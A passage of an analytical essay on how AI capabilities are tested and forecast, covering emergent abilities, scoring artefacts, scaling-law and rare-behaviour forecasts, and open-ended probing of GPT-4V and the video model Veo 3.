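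The estimate also depends on how reviewers define a kind. If they file everything odd under "other", no kind is seen only once and the estimate falls to zero, while very fine distinctions raise it. The estimate doesn't apply directly to a search that deliberately seeks novelty, such as the one by Lu and colleagues, in which about 20% of proposed tasks were still new after 5,000 rounds.

### Testing only for the dangerous abilities

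A developer might object that it doesn't need to know all of this, because most of the 318 million combinations are harmless. It only needs to know whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon, break into computers or do a few other dangerous things, and it can test for those directly.

The case of Claude Mythos Preview supports the objection. Anthropic's testers found the model's security skills before outsiders had access to it, without having to work out which mixture of coding and reasoning had produced them. The same approach works well when every route to some harm passes through one difficult step, because if testers can show that a model doesn't help with that step, they don't need to try every combination of the other skills.

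But the objection holds only for dangers on the developer's list, and even for those, testers need to get as much out of the model as an attacker could. In *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) call the absolute limit of a model's abilities "an increasingly elusive target". They suggest asking what a person or group with given resources could get the model to do in a given time. This question is much narrower, and a developer can repeat the tests when better scaffolds appear. They accept that this approach may still miss things, since a government could combine the model with secret data or special equipment that the developer doesn't have. They cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute.

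The developer also has to decide how low the bound should be. A limit of 30,000 occurrences in 100 million uses might be acceptable for rude replies, but even one occurrence may be too many for working instructions to make a pathogen, and no practical number of random tests would rule that out. The developer then needs evidence that the model cannot do the task even when skilled people try hard to get it to.

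Evidence of a model's limits becomes harder to get as models improve. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models need for AI research are "getting harder to measure". While a model still fails the harder tasks in a well-run test, testers have some basis for setting an upper limit on its ability. Once it passes the hardest task, they know only that it is at least that good.

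## Whether new capabilities can be predicted before they appear

Gaps in testing would matter less if developers could work out in advance what a new model will be able to do. They can already predict its pre-training loss, the average that training lowers, fairly well. The most widely used formula, according to Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, is

loss = e + a/Nˣ + b/Dʸ,

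where N is the number of weights and D the amount of training data. Researchers estimate the constants from small models, then put in the N and D of the model they plan to build. The constant e is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data. But people don't use a model for its loss, and skills may not follow the same kind of curve.

### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

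In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), a group based mostly at Google, collected examples of abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have, which they called emergent. Scores on tests of these abilities stay at the level of guessing through several tenfold increases in training compute and then climb steeply.

One example was a test of adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. GPT-3 models got almost none right until they reached 13 billion weights, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion weights or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

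Even experts who knew a task well could misjudge whether larger models would manage it. In the Word in Context test, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected that the network's design or training objective was the cause. The 540-billion-weight version of Google's PaLM, a much larger model of the same general kind, later did better than guessing.

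Size was not the only thing that mattered, though. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion weights did better than guessing, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. A forecast based only on size would have been wrong about these tasks. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data as one possible reason for PaLM's results.

### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

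*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many sudden jumps in capability come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose a task has 10 steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. If the answer counts only when every step is right, the model succeeds with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting one step right | Average number of steps right | Chance of getting all 10 right |
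|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

As a model improves steadily at single steps, its score for whole answers stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. A small test can miss the start of this rise. If the model has a 50% chance of getting each step right, it gets a ten-step answer right about once in 1,000 attempts, so a test of 100 questions will probably show no successes. This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is not true of real answers, but it still gives curves much like the published ones.

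Even on a single multiple-choice question, a small improvement in a model can produce a large jump in its score. If a model gives the correct option a probability of 30% and a wrong one 32%, it scores zero. A slightly better model that gives the correct option 32% and the wrong one 30% gets full marks.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted only fully correct answers, scores jumped for the larger models. When they instead counted how many tokens would have to change to correct each answer, the same answers improved steadily with model size. With more test questions, they also found that even the smallest model gave some fully correct answers, more than chance would explain.

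"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examines BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the abilities that Wei had marked as emergent there appeared under two scoring rules, one for multiple choice and one that required the answer to match exactly. The paper also describes experiments that deliberately created similar jumps in small image-recognition networks. One network got steadily better at classifying single handwritten characters, but it seemed to acquire the skill suddenly when it got credit only for classifying a whole set correctly.

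This is strong evidence that a scoring rule can create a jump, but it doesn't show that every jump arises this way, and Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim it does. The two groups also disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Wei and colleagues had already found, on six BIG-Bench tasks, that as models grew they assigned more probability to the right answers even while their scores stayed flat. They considered the scoring rule an incomplete explanation, partly because they couldn't use it to predict the model size at which a score would start to rise.

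### What partial credit leaves open

Users usually need the whole answer to be right. A program with one wrong line may not run, and an answer of 9,345 instead of 2,345 is off by 7,000, although only one digit is wrong. A model that gets 90% of single steps right usually fails at a ten-step task, while one that gets 99% right usually succeeds. That is a real change in what users can do with it, even if accuracy on single steps improves smoothly. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, leaves open whether such an ability should still count as emergent.

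A developer could use the formula to predict the surprise, but only if it knows the number of steps and can forecast p very accurately. A forecast that p will be between 92% and 98% puts success on a ten-step task anywhere between 43% and 82%. Longer tasks require an even more accurate forecast. With 100 steps, a model succeeds 37% of the time if p is 99% and 90% of the time if p is 99.9%. A model that notices and corrects its own mistakes will do better than this, but the formula can't be used to calculate how much better.

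Some jumps also remain when researchers give partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports such jumps on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese. The researchers measured the probability models gave to the correct option and the Brier score, which is the squared error of the probabilities. Both measures showed the same sudden improvement as accuracy once pre-training loss fell below a certain level. Schaeffer and colleagues had found that LaMDA's jumps disappeared under the Brier score, but both results may be right, since they concern different models and tasks. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues also saw jumps on MMLU and on a test of common sense when they used probabilities instead of right-or-wrong marks.

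*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports sudden changes in several continuous measures at once, including word length and vocabulary. These are properties of text from very small models and are far removed from useful skills. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, still describes the suddenness of new abilities as contested.

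Performance on a task is hard to forecast while every existing model is just guessing, because the scores don't show whether improvement is one model away or ten. Once scores have started to rise, forecasters can extend the trend.

### Extending trends across existing models

Developers usually train only a few models by the same recipe, too few to show a reliable trend. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) instead used about 100 public models from many developers. They summarised 77 models' scores on eight common benchmarks with three numbers per model, which captured about 97% of the variation between models. The first number, a kind of general ability, captured nearly 80%, and the other two mainly reflected reasoning and programming.

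They then related these summary numbers, S₁, S₂ and S₃, to a model's error rate E on some harder task:

ln(E / (1 − E)) ≈ c + b₁S₁ + b₂S₂ + b₃S₃.

This gives an S-shaped curve, which is nearly flat at first, then steep, then flat again. Performance on a task may seem to jump when researchers plot only three or four models, but to rise smoothly when they plot dozens. Ruan and colleagues report predicting several supposedly emergent abilities using only models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from models weaker than GPT-3.5, and describe the result as precise.

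The GPT-4 result is only partly a forecast, because the formula needs GPT-4's own scores on the simple benchmarks, which can't be measured until the model is built. Forecasting a model that doesn't exist yet also requires predicting those simple scores from its training compute, which adds another source of error. Ruan and colleagues fitted their formulas without the stronger models, then checked the predictions against those models. They also published the fitted formulas in advance so that they could check them on future models, which is a harder test.

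Performance on other tasks may be harder to predict. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as little as 39% of tasks improved reliably with scale, and they write that better scoring rules help with only some of the rest. In their own experiments they predicted only the loss, using models with 4 to 34 million weights to forecast that of a model with 268 million. They had to try 256 combinations of training settings at each size to get an accurate trend. With 16 or fewer, they could not see a reliable one. Researchers who find something unpredictable may therefore have tuned their small models badly. But Lourie and colleagues warn that even with good tuning, small errors compound when one extrapolates to larger models.

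These forecasts also rely on a finding that models with the same pre-training loss have the same capabilities, as long as the pre-training data stay the same. But developers keep changing the data, and pre-training loss doesn't measure what later stages of training add. Forecasting is even harder for outsiders, who rely on public records. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) audits the evidence to check whether forecasters have comparable measurements of the same models. One difficulty it examines is that tests change, as when METR replaced version 1.0 of its time-horizon measurements with version 1.1. A forecaster may then mistake a change in the test for a change in the models.

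### Fine-tuning small models to see an ability early

Snell and colleagues studied the case in which every available model still does no better than guessing. They found that fine-tuning a weak model on examples of a task made it begin to beat guessing at a higher loss, meaning earlier in its development, than prompting alone. More examples moved this point earlier still. They could therefore measure how the point shifted as they used fewer examples, and extend the trend down to the handful that fit in an ordinary prompt.

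They describe the score as a flat line followed by a rising one:

score = B + A × max(E − loss, 0).

B is the score from guessing, A is how steeply the score rises, and E is the loss at which the rise begins. When a model is fine-tuned on D examples, E follows k(ln D)ᵃ + C, where k, a and C are estimated from the results.

They tried this on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models, using copies of the version with 3 billion weights saved at different points in its training. They predicted E for four benchmarks and compared the predictions with the results of the versions with 7 and 13 billion weights. Using all the small copies, they came within 0.1 of the true E on every benchmark, which was their standard for success. A difference of 0.1 in loss changes the typical probability of the true token by about 10%. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differ by only 0.08 in figures published by OpenAI's Pachocki. His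 figures come from different text, so the comparison is rough, but models within 0.1 of each other may still differ considerably.

Snell and colleagues tested how far ahead they could predict by removing the more advanced copies until the predictions failed. On MMLU, they could predict the start of the rise from models trained with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to show it. The factor was 3.9 for school mathematics problems, 2.3 for judging whether sentences are grammatical and 1.9 for the test of common sense. One of the mathematics predictions failed even though another, based on models with less compute, had succeeded. Snell and colleagues point out that OpenAI had made predictions from models with 1,000 times less compute, but on tasks where the smaller models already did better than guessing.

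Larger models could already do all four benchmarks, so the researchers knew that scores would rise. They made one prediction without that knowledge, about APPS, a set of hard programming problems. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion weights, solved only 0.16% of them. The researchers estimated that a Llama 2 model would start to do better at about 325 billion weights, probably between 250 and 500 billion. They could not check this because doing so would require a larger model trained on the same data.

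Snell and colleagues don't know why the method works. Fine-tuning may speed up the learning of a skill, or it may bring out one the small model had already learned. In the second case, the small model already had the capability under the wider definition, which includes what light fine-tuning reveals, and Snell and colleagues detected it rather than predicted it.

### Forecasting rare behaviours

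A developer may also want to know what a finished model will do when millions of people use it. The rule of three gives an upper limit on how often a behaviour occurs after a series of clean tests, but it treats all clean tests alike. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, estimated how likely the model was to show an unwanted behaviour on each query, even if it had not done so. One refused request might have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being answered on another attempt, while a second has a one-in-a-billion chance.

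The highest of these probabilities matter most, because a few queries can account for most of the risk. Jones and colleagues took the 10 highest in their sample and converted each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). In many kinds of data, such scores fall close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rarity. The researchers fitted this line to their 10 scores and extended it to larger samples.

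Suppose the worst of 100 queries gets a forbidden answer once in 10⁶ attempts, and the worst of 1,000 gets one once in 10⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the trend holds, it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in queries. The worst of 10,000 queries would then succeed about once in 460 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60. A developer who had tried each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen no forbidden answers.

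For the main experiment, Jones and colleagues chose 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances and had a Claude model write 100,000 queries about each. They measured the probability that particular harmful text would appear in the answers of four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku, and the versions of both before post-training. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value 86% of the time. In a broader set of experiments, some with as few as 100 queries, the forecasts were that close 72% of the time. Underestimating the probability is the dangerous error, and their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

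The other misses could be very large, and the average error in the broader set was 1.7 powers of 10, or about fiftyfold. In a smaller experiment, the researchers looked for useful instructions in Claude 3.5 Haiku's complete answers, which is closer to what a developer cares about. Their predictions of when some query would succeed in more than half of attempts were correct 75% of the time.

They never forecast for more than 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. They also drew both sets of queries from the same source, whereas real attackers change their questions after seeing what works. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a later, similar forecast. Its researchers wrote 25 versions of each of 309 queries, 7,725 in all, and used 30% of them to predict the risk from the other 70%. The set they predicted was only a little over twice as large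 as the one they measured, which made the task much easier than forecasting the risk from a public release.

### Tasks nobody has thought of

Each of these methods predicts a result on a task or behaviour that someone has already named, so none of them would add a new item to a developer's list of things to test. Ruan and colleagues' method requires other models' scores on the task, and Snell and colleagues' method requires examples of the task with correct answers. Jones and colleagues' method and the 2026 forecast both require a way to recognise the behaviour they predict.

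Three numbers explain 97% of the differences between models, but they reflect only the skills required by the eight benchmarks that people chose. If a task that nobody has thought of resembles those benchmarks, it may well depend on the same three numbers, and a generally stronger model will be better at it. These studies also worked with text. Researchers have since claimed unplanned visual abilities for the video model Veo 3, and no trend in text scores would have led anyone to try those tasks on a video generator.

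New ways of using a model also make its capabilities harder to predict. In the results that Wei and colleagues collected, asking a model to write out its reasoning first beat ordinary prompting only in models with about 100 billion weights or more. Someone who tried it on small models would have had good reason to give it up. Forecasts based on scores from current prompts will miss any gains from prompting methods developed later.

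Pachocki's warning about the next range of loss comes closest to a forecast of abilities that no one has named. It could help a developer decide when to search harder, but not what to search for. Collections like BIG-Bench help a little with what to search for, because hundreds of contributors think of more tasks than one company's testers. In 2022 the largest models still scored no better than chance on dozens of BIG-Bench tasks, which Wei and colleagues called prime candidates for future emergence. They also wrote that "we likely do not know the full scope" of what models could already do.

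When researchers discover that the latest model can do a new task, they can sometimes work out how predictable this was by trying the task on older models whose weights they have kept. If an older model also succeeds, the ability was already there and nobody had looked for it. If the older models fail but come closer with each generation, someone who had thought of the task could have predicted the ability. If they show no progress, even with partial-credit scoring and fine-tuning, thinking of the task earlier would not have been enough to predict it.

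## What researchers found by prompting with images and text

Researchers can only forecast performance on a task that someone has already named. One way to find new tasks is open-ended prompting, which means trying varied inputs on a model, without a fixed test set, to see what it does. In 2023 a group at Microsoft did this at length with GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images, and in 2025 a group at Google DeepMind did the same with Google's video generator Veo 3. The Microsoft group mostly published examples it had chosen, while the DeepMind group also counted failures, so the two studies support rather different conclusions.

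### Microsoft's exploration of GPT-4V

Yang, Li and colleagues (2023) prompted an early version of GPT-4V and presented the results in 124 figures in *The Dawn of LMMs* (large multimodal models). They tested it on receipts, memes, medical images, driving licences, intelligence tests and a coffee machine. They wanted to "discover and preview" what the model might already be able to do, even if not yet reliably.

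Yang and colleagues had three reasons for not simply running existing benchmarks on GPT-4V. Some benchmarks compare a model's description of a picture with a caption that a person wrote, and GPT-4V's descriptions were so much richer than the captions that the comparison no longer measured much. OpenAI had also published little about the training data, so a high score might only mean that the data included the test questions and the model had memorized them. Finally, existing benchmarks would have limited the researchers to tasks that others had already thought of. They considered a new set of benchmarks the ideal solution but left it for later because of the work involved.

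Hand-picked examples can also mislead if the model remembers them from training, so the researchers wrote new questions and tried to use pictures that were not available online or that dated from after April 2023. They said they would point out any exceptions. They also asked the model to explain its reasoning, to check that it had not guessed. They mostly used zero-shot prompts, which give an instruction but no worked examples, because an example can give away part of the answer.

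Yang and colleagues deliberately included abilities that "might otherwise be overlooked after a few unsuccessful trials". They called their approach less rigorous and warned that some of the harder abilities might work only with specially designed prompts, and might not work on other pictures. Including such abilities makes sense in a search, because if a prompt succeeds one time in ten, someone who gives up after three tries has a 73% chance of seeing no successes. But readers can't tell a dependable skill from a lucky answer when they see the successes without a count of the failed attempts.

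The examples also reveal little about what OpenAI knew. They show what outsiders could find, but OpenAI's own staff may have seen much of this already.

### Receipts, arrows and handwriting

In one test, the researchers gave GPT-4V photographs of three receipts, mixed with the questions "How much did I pay for tax?" and "Where is the information?". The model found the tax on each receipt ($3.72, $42.23 and $4.58), gave its location, and correctly added the amounts to get $50.53. In another test, they gave it a photograph of a table with beer on it, followed by a photograph of the menu. It matched the brand to a price of $6, counted two beers and answered $12. To do this, the model combined reading, matching, counting and multiplying across two pictures.

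Sometimes the wording of the prompt supplied much of the solution. The researchers showed GPT-4V three pictures from a two-by-two puzzle and asked what the missing fourth would look like. It replied vaguely that this would probably be some variation on a diamond or a star. When they told it to find the pattern in the left column, apply that pattern to the picture at the top right, and describe the result, it gave the right answer, a star with a dot in the centre. This shows that GPT-4V could carry out the steps once somebody had listed them, but not that it could have worked them out itself.

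Yang and colleagues placed the most emphasis on their finding that GPT-4V could interpret marks drawn on a picture. In this technique, which they named visual referring prompting, the user gives an instruction by drawing or writing on the image. Previously, a program directing a model to part of a picture might supply the coordinates of a box or crop the picture to that part. With GPT-4V, people could point things out as they would to another person. The researchers marked one cell in a dense table of scores, and the model read out the number, 122.3, and named the right row and column. They also circled a glass on a restaurant table, wrote the numbers 1 and 2 beside two bottles, and asked which bottle the drink had come from. The model chose the water over the beer because the liquid in the glass was clear.

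In another example, the question appeared in the picture, next to one side of a right-angled triangle whose other sides were 4 and 8. The typed prompt asked only for an answer to the question in the figure, with intermediate steps. GPT-4V read the question, applied Pythagoras' theorem and got √80, or about 8.94.

People could also mix these methods. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4V the same pattern puzzle in two formats. One version was a single large image, with the important column circled and the question written in the picture. The other had the small pictures cut out and placed between the sentences of the prompt. Earlier multimodal models had mostly needed their input in one fixed arrangement, and Yang and colleagues present GPT-4V's ability to accept either as one of its main advances.

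*Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V* (2023) tested the idea of drawing on images in a more controlled way. GPT-4V was relatively poor at grounding, which means connecting words with exact places in a picture. The researchers overlaid the regions of an image with marks that a model can easily name in its reply, such as numbers. They also built benchmarks for grounding, compared GPT-4V with and without the marks, and reported that the marks improved its grounding "drastically".

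This kind of comparison keeps the model and the questions the same and changes only the marks. If the score rises, that shows part of the model's weakness came from how people had prompted it, which the earlier examples could not establish.

### Whether models learn from worked examples

Yang and colleagues also tried showing GPT-4V one or two solved examples before the real question. They thought that this could make the model more reliable, but that the examples did not consistently give it new abilities. In *Mimicking or Reasoning* (2025), Huang, Zhu and colleagues tested how multimodal models use such examples.

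They first tested two older open models, OpenFlamingo and IDEFICS2, on two collections of questions about pictures. When the examples came from the same collection as the question, OpenFlamingo's accuracy rose steadily as it received more of them. When they came from the other collection, more examples helped little or not at all, and sometimes made the results worse. The extra examples were correct and the type of task was the same, so a model that had learned a method from them should have improved in both cases.

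Much of the gain may have come from the format of the answers. The scoring program accepted only exact matches with a listed answer, so it could reject a correct two-word reply if the list had a one-word answer. Examples from the same collection taught the model which kind of reply the program would accept. An automated judge, a model that scores another model's answers, is less strict about format, and Huang and colleagues say using one would shrink the gain drastically. They also found cases in which a model copied an answer from one of the examples.

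Two older models are limited evidence, so the researchers also tested newer ones, including Gemini 2.0 and several versions of Qwen2.5-VL, using examples that gave the reasoning as well as the answer. The number of examples and the way the researchers chose them made little difference. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, VL-Rethinker-7B scored 90.2% with either one example or eight, while LLaVA-CoT fell from 92.8% to 90.5%. When the examples contained only answers, LLaVA-CoT fell further, from 91.5% to 84.8%.

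These results concern questions that a model can attempt without any examples. Other tasks require examples, such as working out which arithmetic operation an invented symbol stands for. A model that succeeds at such a task with new symbols must have learned something from the examples. The experiments also cover no model newer than early 2025. Still, if a score jumps after two worked examples, the model may already have had the skill and learned only how to write down the answer, in which case the first test was faulty.

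### Eleven apples

In a small experiment on wording, Yang and colleagues showed GPT-4V a photograph of 11 apples in rows of four, four and three, and worded the request to count them in five different ways.

| What the prompt asked for | Apples per row in the reply | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Count the apples | none given | 12 |
| Count them, thinking step by step | none given | 12 |
| Count them row by row | 4, 3, 4 | 11 |
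| Count the rows, then the apples in each row, then add up | 5, 4, 6 | 15 |
| Act as an expert in counting, and go row by row to be sure of the right answer | 4, 4, 3 | 11 |

The total for the same photograph ranged from 11 to 15. More detailed instructions didn't reliably help, since the fourth prompt gave the most exact procedure and produced the worst count. The reply to the second prompt listed sensible precautions, such as not counting any apple twice, but gave the same wrong number as before. This suggests that a model's explanation isn't reliable evidence that it hasn't guessed.

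The third reply has the right total only because two mistakes cancel out. A benchmark that scored only totals would have given it the same full marks as the fifth reply, which got every row right.

Yang and colleagues explain the last result by the way language models learn. Such models imitate texts of very mixed quality, so a user who wants a good answer should ask for one. This may be true, but five replies about one photograph are poor evidence for it. The researchers knew that the answer was 11 and went on changing the wording until the model gave it. Suppose that wording made no difference at all, and that GPT-4V had a 20% chance of counting every row correctly whatever anyone typed. The chance of at least one perfect count in five attempts would be

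1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

The successful prompt would then seem to have caused the correct answer, even though the model got it by chance. If the wording did matter, it is still unclear whether the expert role or the appeal to be sure of the answer helped, because the fifth prompt differs from the third in both.

A user who did not already know the right answer would have had no way to choose between the replies, two of which were 12, two 11 and one 15. Testing whether the expert prompt works would mean settling on its wording first, then trying it and the plain prompt several times each on perhaps a hundred new photographs.

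### Google DeepMind's study of Veo 3

Google released Veo 3 in July 2025 as a tool for making short video clips. About two months later, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* that it could also do many tasks for which engineers normally build separate programs. They gave the model a picture, which became the first frame, and a written instruction, and the model continued the scene for eight seconds.

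The main skill was turning a question into a scene. To make Veo 3 find the edges in a photograph, the researchers asked for a video in which the edges turn into black outlines and everything else fades away. To test whether it could pick out the blue ball among several, they asked for the blue ball to start glowing.

They tried 62 tasks in this exploratory part, made 12 videos for each, and judged for themselves how many had succeeded. A few of the results:

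| Task | Successful videos out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Sharpen a blurred photograph | 12 |
| Edit a picture by following doodles drawn on it | 12 |
| Find the edges in a photograph | 11 |
| Complete a 4×4 Sudoku | 8 |
| Drive a robot to the blue area | 7 |
| Cover each object in a photograph with its own colour | 4 |
| Lead a mouse through a maze to the cheese | 2 |
| Colourise a picture | 1 |
| Pop numbered bubbles in order | 1 |

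Wiedemer and colleagues say that nobody had explicitly trained video models for such tasks, except for removing noise from an image, which is close to how these models learn. But Veo 3's training data may well have included similar examples, such as people solving mazes and Sudokus, because developers train video models on huge collections of material from the web.

The researchers took any success rate above zero as a sign that the model has the ability, and a rate near one as a sign that it can perform the task reliably. On at least five tasks, the model succeeded only once in 12 videos. If its true success rate on a task is one in 12, the chance that all 12 videos fail is (11/12)¹², or 35%, so about a third of the abilities at that level would have looked absent. Even after 12 successes in 12 videos, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 78%.

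The counts also depend on what the judge accepts. In one task, a person had to get a walnut out of an aquarium. The person used a tool to do it in 11 of the 12 videos, but in 10 of those the tool passed through the glass.

### What the measured tests added

For seven tasks, the researchers used larger test sets and made another 17,640 videos, for a total of 18,384. About half of the additional videos came from Veo 2, the previous version. In most of these tests, the researchers gave a model ten attempts per picture and counted the picture as solved if any attempt succeeded, a measure called pass@10.

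In the maze test, a red circle had to reach a green one. A program tracked the red circle through every frame and rejected the video if the circle crossed a wall. Veo 3 solved 78% of the smallest mazes at least once in ten attempts (pass@10), compared with 14% for Veo 2. If all the mazes were equally hard, Veo 3 would need only a 14% chance of success per attempt to get that score. At that rate, ten attempts work well for a user who can check answers automatically, but a user who had to rely on the first video would usually get a failed attempt.

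Allowing ten attempts also makes success by chance more likely. In another test, Veo had to take the animals out of a photograph and line them up, and got credit if the number of animals was right. There were between one and nine animals, so a random guess is right one time in nine, and ten guesses include a right one 69% of the time. Veo 3's best score was 93%, which is clearly better than guessing, but by less than the score alone suggests. Veo 2 did about as well as chance.

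More attempts didn't help with every task. In a set of visual analogies, Veo 3 saw a change made to one object and had to apply it to another. It managed changes of colour and size, but with reflections and rotations it scored below the one in three expected from guessing. When the researchers took the most common answer from several attempts at these, accuracy fell as they added attempts, because the model usually made the same mistake of reflecting or rotating the object along the wrong axis.

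Veo 3 scored 0.77 on edge detection, and the best specialised program scored 0.90. Part of the gap came from the test, which counted Veo 3's outlines of leaves and tyre profiles as errors because the people who prepared the correct answers had not traced them. The Microsoft researchers had run into the same problem with captions.

For anyone who explores models by hand, the most useful result was how much the wording of a prompt mattered. Veo 3 had to complete a coloured pattern on a grid so that the right half mirrored the left. The researchers tried ten prompts on 25 recognisable shapes and 25 random patterns. With the best prompt, which told the model to reflect the pattern instantly and leave the existing part alone, Veo 3 solved 48% of the shapes and 68% of the random patterns. With a prompt asking for a smooth, realistic animation that completes the pattern, it solved 12% and 4%. The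 difference on the random patterns is far too large to be due to chance.

One of the ten prompts began by telling Veo 3 that it was a master symmetry solver, much as the Microsoft researchers had called GPT-4V an expert in counting. With this prompt, Veo 3 solved 24% and 8%. The prompt also differed from the best one in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the expert role, but the role clearly didn't guarantee a good result.

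Veo 3 tends to keep things moving, so it would often solve a task and then spoil the solution by animating it further. The researchers found that they could prevent this by asking for a spinning colour wheel in the corner, which gave the model something to animate without changing the solution. The model also separated objects from their background better when they asked for a green background instead of a white one, possibly because so much film footage uses green screens. A benchmark designer would probably not have thought of either prompt without first experimenting with the model.

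Drawing on the picture, or visual referring prompting, worked only for some tasks. Veo 3 followed the doodles in all 12 videos, although the typed prompt said only that changes should happen instantly. But when the researchers drew arrows to show which way balls or cars should move, the model could not follow them consistently. Testing only one of these tasks would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

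### The language model in front of the video model

In Google's service for developers, a language model rewrites each prompt before it reaches Veo. Wiedemer and colleagues acknowledge that this rewriter probably solved some of the tasks, such as the Sudoku. They treated the rewriter and Veo as a single system, but they also tested Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro on its own. When given the pictures for the robot navigation, maze and symmetry tasks, it could not reliably solve them.

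This makes it unlikely that the rewriter explains the main results on mazes and symmetry, but it doesn't rule out that explanation for the other tasks. "Not reliably" is also weak evidence where the video model itself succeeds only occasionally, because a rewriter that occasionally found the answer could account for those successes.

Later work suggests that a rewriter can matter a good deal. For *RULER-Bench* (2025), researchers used OpenAI's o3 model to rewrite prompts so that they described the expected outcome. Veo 3.1 and Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, then followed the rules of the tasks substantially better. Both still struggled, which shows that a video model can have trouble depicting an outcome correctly even when the prompt describes it.

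How the work is divided between the two parts matters for explaining the ability and for predicting whether a different video generator would have it. It makes little difference to what users can do with the service, because they get both parts together.

### Replies to the Veo 3 study

In October 2025, Guo, Chen and colleagues gave a less favorable assessment in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* They built a benchmark, MME-CoF, with 12 categories, including spotting details, rotating shapes, physics, reading charts and medical images. CoF stands for "chain of frames", the DeepMind group's term for solving a problem step by step in successive frames of a video, as a language model may do by writing out its reasoning.

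Five experts chose the cases, mostly from existing benchmarks, and turned each question into instructions for a video. One case, described in the supplement to *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?*, began as a geometry problem about finding the side of a rectangle inside a circle. The video prompt was only to draw a line from A to C, the diagonal that a person would draw on the way to the answer, so the test covers one step of the reasoning. Veo 3 made six videos for each case, and the researchers rated the result good, moderate or bad.

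The video model did well when the task was short and the important object was easy to see. In one figure, it connected two points correctly in five of six videos. It failed on small or half-hidden objects and on long mazes with many branches. In counting tasks, the objects often moved or changed during the count. When asked to show how to handle a cucumber, it produced a new cucumber instead of using the one in the picture. A green box drawn to mark a container's position caused it to invent things. Guo and colleagues concluded that video models are "not yet reliable" as reasoners on their own, though they may be useful alongside a model built for reasoning.

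Both groups can be right, because Wiedemer and colleagues took one success in 12 as a sign of an ability, while Guo and colleagues wanted to know whether the ability was reliable. A model that succeeds one time in 12 has a 59% chance of failing in six videos out of six, and MME-CoF would then record a success rate of zero. Guo and colleagues also used one carefully written prompt per case. Wording alone moved Veo 3's score on random patterns between 4% and 68%, so the prompt may have caused some of the failures they recorded.

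Wiedemer and colleagues argue more generally that a model that fails with one version of a task may succeed with another. A maze, for example, can be a black-and-white grid, a video game or an overhead photograph of a flat. They therefore treat all their scores as lower bounds, even on tasks Veo 3 failed, such as folding laundry or getting a sofa through a narrow door. The logic is sound, but it could be used to explain away any failure. Showing that Veo 3 can demonstrate how to fold a shirt still requires finding a prompt that makes it do so.

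The evidence from 2026 is mixed. *ViGoR-Bench* (2026) describes an "illusion of reasoning" in which the videos look consistent and lifelike but the solution is wrong. The video generator Kling 1.6 scored 77.0% for visual quality during the process and 1.6% for reaching the right result. *Thinking in Frames* (2026) is more favourable. It reports strong results in path planning and tangram puzzles on kinds of example the model had not been tuned for. Generating a longer video helped the model with more complicated paths, as one would expect if the frames serve as steps in the solution.

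*V-ReasonBench* (2025) compared Veo 3.1 with Nano Banana, a Google model that produces single images, and found the video model better at physics and multi-step problems and the image model strong on fixed structures. This also suggests that the intermediate frames help the video model reach an answer. But a video can end in the right picture after an impossible event, like the tool passing through the glass, so *Beyond the Last Frame* (2025) proposes judging the process as well as the final frame. *VGI-Bench* (August 2026) uses goal-directed procedures in natural scenes and adds controls for whether a task is feasible. Another follow-up, *MME-CoF-Pro* (2026), tests models with hints in words and in pictures.

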